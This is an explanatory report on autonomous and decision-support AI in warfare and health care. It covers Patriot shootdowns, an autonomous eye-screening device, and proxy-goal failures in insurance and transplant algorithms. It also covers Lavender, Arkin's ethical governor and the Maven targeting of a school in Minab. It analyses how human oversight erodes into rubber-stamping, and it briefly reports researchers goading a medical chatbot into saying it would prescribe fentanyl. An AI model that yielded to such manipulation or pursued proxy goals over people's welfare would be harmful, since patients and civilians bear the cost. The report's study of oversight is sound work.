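# Autonomous AI Decisions in War and Health Care: How They Go Wrong and How Humans Oversee Them

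## How AI systems make or shape decisions in war and medicine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognising an object in an image, estimating a risk or answering a question. In most current systems, a learning algorithm fits a mathematical function to a large set of past examples, so engineers do not write out the rules for the task. Armed forces use AI to pick out objects in surveillance footage, propose targets and guide drones. Clinics and hospitals use it to read scans, screen for disease, put urgent patients first and draft notes. Some of these systems make autonomous decisions, which take effect without a person approving each one. Others provide decision support, which means they propose, rank or score options and a person formally decides.

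In both war and medicine, a wrong decision can kill someone, and people now have to work out how much of a decision to hand over to machines. This question is older than modern AI. Some weapons that choose their own targets run on rules that engineers wrote decades ago, and much of the practical experience with delegating lethal decisions comes from these weapons.

### The stages of a decision

A decision in war or medicine has six stages: sense (collect data), classify (work out what the data show), recommend (propose a course of action), approve (authorise it), act, and review (check afterwards whether the decision was right). A machine can take over any of these stages, so "automated" is a vague description unless it is clear which stages the machine performs.

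Patriot is an air-defence missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with it as an engineering psychologist. A radar detects an object in the air and a computer classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). The crew add what they know from outside the system and apply the rules of engagement, the orders that state when they may fire. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot then launches only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the approve stage from the person to the machine without changing the hardware. Hawley describes automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement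 logic.

The medical counterpart is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 900 people at ten primary care sites, run by a team that included people from the manufacturer. A clinic staff member with four hours of training takes four photographs of the retinas. One algorithm checks focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view within seconds, so that the operator can retake a bad picture. Other algorithms look for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a final one combines their findings to decide whether the patient has more than mild disease. The doctor receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in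 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The device sends the result straight to the patient's health record, as *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes, and no clinician has to read the photographs.

| Stage | Patriot | Eye-screening device |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Radar | Clinic staff take photographs; software checks their quality |
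| Classify | Computer, with outside information from the crew | Software |
| Recommend | Computer | Software |
| Approve | Semi-automatic mode: operator. Automatic mode: nobody, though an operator can halt the launch | Nobody |
| Act | Interceptor flies to the target; operator can abort it in flight | Patient gets a referral or a date to return |
| Review | Military inquiry after an incident | Specialist examines referred patients; the rest wait for the next screening |

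Specialists check only the eye device's positive results, and they examine those patients before any treatment starts. Patients with negative results go home, and under the normal procedure nobody examines their eyes again for a year.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers picture the stages as a loop to describe the human role. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and no one can review or stop the individual decision in time.

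US military policy divides weapons in nearly the same way. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised one does the same, but an operator can monitor and halt it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that these categories depend on what the operator does and have little to do with how advanced the technology is. For example, a guided missile that steers itself to a target the operator picked is still semi-autonomous.

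In the field, it can be hard to tell whether the operator or the weapon chose a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers the ones they hit.

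Under these definitions, a human is in the loop when Patriot is in semi-automatic mode and on the loop when it is in automatic mode. With the eye device, a human is out of the loop when the photographs are read but in the loop for treatment.

Decision support always formally leaves the decision to a person, but that person changes the outcome only if they have time to review the case and information that did not come from the same software. If either is missing, the machine's classification determines the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence should prevail, also makes people less likely to overrule the software.

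People added an approval step to the Patriot missile system, and it failed anyway. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet. Commanders then kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire, and the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F-18. Hawley concludes from his years with the system that automation in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is "de facto fully automated".

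Targeting software raises the same worry on a larger scale. The US military's Maven Smart System helps staff find and choose targets. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In medicine, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and grouped the ways clinicians work with AI into three: the AI acts as an assistant or second reader, sorts cases or passes some of them to a clinician, or drafts something for a clinician to verify and sign. Drafting seems the most exposed to rubber-stamping, because clinics adopt it partly to save time and careful checking uses up the time saved.

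Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, follow philosophers who hold that meaningful control depends on whether people and machines together stay responsive to human reasons, and whether someone can answer for the result. On this view, a nominal human presence or a formal veto is not enough.

### Error and misalignment

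An AI system can cause a bad outcome through *error*, when it fails at the task it was given, or through *misalignment*, when it performs well on the goal it was given or has learned, but that goal differs from what people value.

The Tornado was an error: Patriot's computer classified a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile. The logic behind automatic mode comes closer to misalignment. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that it came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack a missed warhead is so much worse than a wasted interceptor that a designer can accept a very high risk of firing at the wrong thing. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where the wrong thing may be an allied pilot. Logic that served Safeguard's goal well brought the wrong trade-off with it. (Hawley himself puts most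 of the weight on what he calls brittleness, a poor ability to handle ambiguous cases, so the two faults are hard to pull apart in the actual shootdowns.)

In the eye trial, human graders at a reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of the 819 people with complete results. The device detected 173 of these cases and missed 25.

Misalignment shows up in people with signs of other eye disease. Six of 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got no referral, nor did 13 of 26 with changes that can point to macular degeneration. The makers had built the device to detect only retinopathy, but the patients presumably cared about any threat to their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues defend the narrow goal on the grounds that good evidence supports early detection of retinopathy, while comparable evidence does not yet exist for glaucoma or macular degeneration.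 They also estimate that only about two of the 819 participants might have gone home with unnoticed glaucoma, and they caution that the numbers are too small to support more than an observation. Their defence seems fair, but even a perfect retinopathy detector would send the same patients home, because better accuracy does not widen the device's goal.

### The rules that already apply

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. *Distinction* requires attackers to attack only military targets, which means telling combatants from civilians. *Proportionality* forbids attacking even a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

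Image recognition is relevant mostly to distinction. Even if software correctly identifies a rocket launcher beside a block of flats, whether a strike would be proportionate depends on how many people are at home and what the attacker would gain by destroying the launcher today. That gain depends on the commander's plan, which a camera can't record. The UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make such assessments, Anews reported from treaty talks in Geneva in November 2026. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated identification and engagement can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both positions could be right, since better aim reduces the harm from misses but proportionality must still be assessed.

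Medical ethicists commonly name four duties: benefit patients, avoid harming them, respect their choices and treat them fairly. All four apply to the eye device. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, so a quick test at an ordinary appointment could do a lot of good. That benefit has to be weighed against the harm from the 25 cases the device missed. Respecting patients' choices means letting them decline the test or ask for a specialist.

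Abràmoff and colleagues found that race, ethnicity and sex had no significant effect on accuracy, but this finding covers only people with complete results. Black participants made up 28% of that group and 47% of the 73 people whose results the team could not analyse. The team reported no significant difference by race between the two groups, and 40 of the 73 were missing the human grading rather than the device's output. The gap is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove unfairness.

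A clinician owes these duties to the patient the decision is about. In war, the decision is about a potential target, and the law of war permits an attacker to kill that person if they are a lawful target. The law's main protections are for civilians.

### What makes oversight easier or harder

Hawley judges that a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to take a direct part in the engagement. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force tried to restore human approval by requiring its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because missiles often arrive before permission does. Retinopathy progresses slowly enough that doctors see people with mild disease once a year, and a clinic could wait a week for a human reading if it had someone to do it. Time pressure also varies within each field. Software that flags strokes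 has to work quickly, while military planners may choose a fixed target days ahead.

Enemies also try to fool weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, and new tests whenever a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming cannot get its operator's approval, which gives armies a reason to stop requiring it. Medical software can also receive bad inputs, such as a retinal photograph spoiled by a cataract, but these problems don't come from an opponent adapting to the software. Medical chatbots open to the public are more exposed to deliberate manipulation. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* describes how researchers goaded a chatbot from the company Doctronic into saying it would prescribe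 fentanyl. Doctronic's co-founder replied that the system blocks requests for opioids.

People can correct a system only if they find out when it was wrong. Specialists see the patients the eye device refers, so they can catch its false alarms, but its missed cases are discovered only if the patient returns. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* identifies the loss of continual feedback as the drawback of removing the clinician from the reading. In Iraq, the US Army learned of its Patriot errors because its own side had lost two aircraft. When a weapon hits a civilian car in territory the attacker does not control, there may be nobody to tell the attacker, and the strike can stay recorded as a success.

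Consent justifies some medical risks, since patients can refuse the photograph. In war, neither the target of a weapon nor the family next door can refuse, so their protection has to come from other safeguards.

Acts of war are also harder to reverse. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight but can't undo an impact. An unnecessary referral means an extra appointment for the patient. A missed case of retinopathy can often still be caught in time at the next screening, especially since the device detected the disease in all 16 participants who had the proliferative form, the most severe. Many other medical acts, such as surgery or giving a wrong dose, are harder to correct. The eye device is a comparatively easy case for autonomy partly because it doesn't treat patients.

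### What is in use in late 2026

Autonomous weapons have been used longest in air defence. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior Pentagon official who named Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as decades-old examples. An older briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

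Attack drones can often operate more autonomously than militaries let them. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars on its own since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can select and attack targets without an operator. Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously in Libya, and its maker denies that it did.

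US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons. It knows of no report that the US has deployed any, but also of no official statement that it has not. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, disclosed a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. This would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update of the directive, and Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary what would protect troops and allies if the update cut testing short or limited human judgement.

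The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, some of which identify targets automatically, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The number that will fire without approval is not public. Anews notes that public information does not always show how much a human was involved, even in attacks that have already happened.

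Medicine is more open, and only a small part of it is autonomous. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, and cleared a second eye-screening system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of another system, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients, by a team that includes the maker's staff. Each of these systems answers one narrow question. When The Spokesman-Review looked into it in mid-2026, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, and people were still overseeing the decisions in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats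 that figure, but it does not show how many patients have had a result that no clinician reviewed.

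## Goals that leave out what people value

Anyone who sets up a decision system must first state its goal. A hospital board can vote to "help the patients who need it most", but engineers can train software only on what someone has recorded as a number or a label, and databases don't record need directly. Engineers therefore pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, and train the system to perform better on it. Where the proxy differs from what people care about, further improvement on it stops helping, and the harm tends to fall on the people for whom the proxy was a poor substitute.

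This fault is easy to miss because engineers usually test a system against the same proxy they trained it on, so software that accurately predicts the wrong quantity still scores well.

### Cost in place of need

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as more nursing time or more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to rank patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software calculated each patient's score from insurance data such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores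 of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records to see how ill patients with the same score were.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. This happened because the software predicted the next year's health care costs. It predicted them well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses.

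Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and $800 on patients in another, and a programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $4,000. Patients in the first group qualify with four conditions, while those in the second need five. With more accurate cost forecasts, the programme would only apply this difference more strictly.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* measured the effect of the bias by simulating a fairer cut-off, replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who got extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

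The researchers also tried changing what the model predicted. When they trained it to predict total costs, 14% of the top-scoring patients were Black, compared with 27% when they used the same data to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with them on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

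A hospital that only wanted to hold down spending could defend the original target, since the software did find expensive patients. The new target is still a proxy. It gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure, and it counts only diagnosed conditions, so it may still underestimate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to make the gap much smaller only because they had a second measure of health to compare with the first.

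### Which years of life count

The British scheme for allocating donor livers started from a goal much closer to what people value. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A national scheme now offers livers donated after brain death to named patients, usually according to a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is how long the patient is estimated to survive after a transplant minus how long they are estimated to survive on the waiting list, with a separate statistical model for each estimate.

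Ranking patients only by predicted survival on the waiting list would favour those closest to death, even if a transplant would barely help them. Ranking them only by predicted survival after surgery would favour those most likely to do well, even if they could safely wait. Subtracting the first prediction from the second seems a reasonable compromise.

However, the score counts survival only over the next five years. A 30-year-old might live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 62-year-old might live one year without and 15 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient would gain 37 years and the older patient 14. But the score counts only two of the younger patient's years and four of the older patient's, so the older patient gets the liver.

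After the scheme began, donor livers shifted from younger to older patients. Death rates evened out across age groups, and short-term mortality on the waiting list fell. People who think every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait can call this a success. Those who think a 30-year-old has more life to lose will object that the five-year limit leaves out the later years a younger patient could gain. Better prediction can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the score should count.

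Some other complaints about the score concern its accuracy. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported results that made little clinical sense and argued for more transparency. Such results point to errors, which better data or a better model may fix. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* sets out methods for updating the estimates behind the score, but updated estimates would not by themselves change how many years the score counts.

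### A forecast of days that may have become a limit

American courts are hearing a dispute over whether an insurer let a forecast replace medical judgement. The insurer is part of UnitedHealth and is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which provide older Americans' government-funded health benefits through private companies. The forecast comes from nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient who has just left hospital with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

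Patients' families sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023, and most of the story so far is their allegations. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of the industry, summarises them. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because the algorithm had determined that he was done. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports the complaint's allegation that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the model.

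UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, said that staff use it as a guide to tell families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

If the 1% target existed as described, it would have turned the forecast from a planning aid into a limit. Suppose the tool gives the median stay of similar past patients. Half of those patients stayed longer. The median is harmless for planning, but using it as a limit would cut off about half of patients too early, even if the forecast were perfect.

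The "90% error rate" that social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which says that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the figure is weak evidence about patients who didn't appeal.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those that were appealed. The contractor NaviHealth handled half of all requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work in-house and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed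 97% of NaviHealth's refusals that were appealed.

Together, these figures mean that insurers reversed about 17% of all refusals, upheld about 1% and never reviewed the other 82%. If the reversals were right, the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. The inspectors concluded that some people had at first been refused care they needed. But the inspectors' figures cover admissions, while Lokken's family is suing over the length of a stay. The inspectors' summary also does not mention nH Predict.

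In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, which is a narrower question than whether the tool was accurate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to supplant physicians, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The timing suggests they may have contributed to the increase, but other company policies may have changed in the same years. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage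 decisions.

The case is far from a verdict. The families want to represent all affected members. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that these members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were supposed to buy a proper review of claims. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, gave the families until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the other steps. The case was due to be ready for trial in December 2027 under the court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), but that date may now be later.

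Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In August 2025, a judge let claims including fraud and breach of contract proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By July 2026, the plaintiffs had not yet filed their motion to represent a wider class, and both sides were asking for more time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

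### Lavender

The best-known military case also rests on disputed accounts. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an April 2024 investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, described software that the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials (+972 Magazine, 2024). The two publications shared the material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage did not independently confirm the account.

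According to the officers, analysts gave Lavender information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as training examples. The software then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for people with similar traits, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit gave examples of what could raise someone's score in a system like this, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

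The score measured how closely a person resembled known militants, which is a proxy for being one. The officers said staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the software right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

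The Conversation describes two other systems used alongside Lavender: Habsora, which proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family. The officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. For some senior commanders, it accepted more than 100.

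The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and it described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and officers weigh the expected military advantage against civilian harm for every strike. These statements contradict the officers on how long people spent on each case and whether fixed allowances existed, and no public record shows which account is correct.

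If the officers are right, people made many of the decisions that shaped the list. One said that its length kept changing with how broadly staff defined a Hamas operative, and that under a broad definition the software began to bring up police officers and civil defence workers. Another said that the developers had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants, among the training examples.

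One way to separate machine error from human choice is to ask what would still have gone wrong if Lavender had made no errors in the task its users gave it.

| Part of the process, as the officers described it | Where it came from | Would perfect accuracy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian on the list who had a militant's name or old phone | Software error | Yes |
| Police and civil defence workers on the list | Staff's choice of training examples and cut-off | No |
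| A review of about 20 seconds | Army practice | No, though it would matter less |
| Strikes on family homes | Commanders' choice, with help from tracking software | No |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Commanders' choice | No |

The last row probably matters most for the number of deaths. In ten strikes on junior suspects, a 10% error rate means about one wrongly chosen target. An allowance of 15 civilians per strike permits up to 150 civilian deaths in the same ten strikes, even if every suspect is a militant, though the actual toll could be far lower. A debate about only the error rate would leave out this allowance, which better software would not have reduced.

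A fixed allowance is also a proxy. Proportionality requires a separate judgement about each attack, but an officer who looks up the allowance for a target's rank is using rank as a stand-in for military advantage. Nobody then has to consider what killing a particular junior fighter at that time would achieve.

### Writing values in as constraints

One response is to add the missing values to the system as rules it may not break. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this idea for weapons in the 2000s with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it blocks any attack that breaks a rule.

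The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "target identified" or "target near a hospital". It then checks the attack against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single violation blocks the attack. Next it checks whether the mission orders require an attack. If they do, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that destroys the target with the least harm to others. When it blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator.

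In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because its rules protect cultural sites. In another, a convoy stands between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

The cemetery case shows the strengths of such rules. A list of protected places is explicit, lawyers can read it before the mission, and fatigue or anger can't affect how the governor enforces it. But the rule applies only one test, whether an identified target is near a cultural site. It would also protect fighters firing mortars from between the graves, although a site can lose its protection under the law of war when fighters use it for an attack. Programmers could add an exception, but only if they anticipated the situation.

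The governor's decision also depends on the first statement, "target identified", being correct. Arkin's group explicitly assumed that future sensors could tell fighters from civilians and report how certain they were. If Lavender had supplied a wrong identification, the governor would still have applied its rules as designed, but to the wrong man.

To decide whether the harm to the taxi's passengers was acceptable, the governor used a table that set how much collateral damage was allowed at each of five levels of military necessity: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The group called these values purely hypothetical. A working version would need real ones, and someone would have to decide whether a convoy is level 2 and whether a taxi full of people counts as "low" damage. The reported Israeli allowance of 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant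 has the same form as a row in this table. A governor using that number would have approved the strikes the officers described, unless another rule stopped them. Coding proportionality as a constraint still requires a person to judge what is proportionate, and to do so before anyone knows what a particular attack would gain.

Arkin said he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design, according to Hyman. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues later looked for a way to assess whether a weapon is legally and ethically ready before an army deploys it.

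He also told Weng that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care. This approach suits some medical rules well, such as a ban on prescribing a drug to someone allergic to it, because nearly every patient wants that rule kept. Other rules are harder to set because patients want different things. Two 85-year-old women with the same hip fracture may both be forecast to spend 20 days in a nursing facility. One would accept a higher risk of falling to sleep in her own bed next week, while the other lives alone and is afraid to leave before she can climb the stairs. A minimum stay of 20 days would override the first woman's wishes, and a maximum of 20 days would harm the second.

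A constraint can still help both women if it governs how the decision is made. An insurer could require a physician to examine a patient and ask what she wants before anyone ends her cover. The physician would need more than 20 seconds to do this, but software can check that it was done without working out the right decision for each woman.

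## Decisions made from old, missing or misleading data

A system with a well-chosen goal can still fail if its data are wrong, so the second step in setting one up is to check its data. A record may be out of date because the world has changed since someone made it. An accurate record can also be misleading if it reflects what people did about a case as much as the case itself, as when a patient survives because doctors treated her aggressively. Engineers may also build a system using one set of cases and users may apply it to cases of a different kind, which statisticians call *distribution shift*.

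A model's output looks just as confident with old, missing or misleading data as it does with good data. For example, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying combines age, blood pressure and other numbers in a formula that engineers fitted to past patients. A result of 5% means, at best, that about one in 20 past patients with similar numbers died. The formula has no term for whether the blood pressure reading is a week old, why the earlier patients survived, or whether this hospital's patients resemble them.

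A database entry usually carries even less warning, because it gives a category without a probability. Suppose an intelligence agency lists 1,000 military sites, and each year 1% of those still in military use become civilian. After ten years without updates, about 96 entries are wrong, and on a screen they look the same as the other 904.

An entry of this kind appears to have led the United States to destroy a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. The entry passed through the Maven Smart System before it became a target.

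### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Maven Smart System is the project's main software platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works.

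The platform first puts data from many sources on one map. Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models then mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. When a user selects a target, the software compares the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and can watch the result. Language models, which process and produce text, let users ask the system questions in ordinary English. They also find patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

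Staff used to do this work by hand across eight or nine systems. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, estimated that they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the military used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times the number CSIS thinks was possible before.

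CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The exercise result is impressive, but it concerns speed and staffing and does not show how often the underlying intelligence was right. Staff may also have noticed disagreements between sources during the hours they once spent gathering data.

Maven also displays information of very different ages. A yellow box on live video comes from a picture taken seconds ago, but a site's classification comes from an intelligence database, where an analyst may have entered it ten years ago. According to published accounts, the Minab error came from the database, so it had little to do with the accuracy of Maven's image recognition.

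### How a school stayed on the target list

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and on more than two dozen other people who explained procedures or background. The Pentagon has not published its own report, so outsiders can't check what the officials said. Several other news reports repeat Bloomberg's findings but don't independently confirm them.

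The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the US database still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The officials said the school operated openly.

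In 2019 at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database targeting staff use. The US government therefore had the information seven years before the strike but kept it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, since imagery from about 2019 should have shown walls from 2017 and a playground from 2018. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or people may have looked at a playground and seen part of a base. Newer images would fix the first problem and sharper images the second, but the third calls for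 a reviewer who has not already read that the site is military.

Staff then had little time to find the mistake while planning the war. According to the officials, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and the Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took several minutes. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days after negotiations with Iran collapsed. A reviewer who went through 1,000 targets in three 12-hour days would have about two minutes for each.

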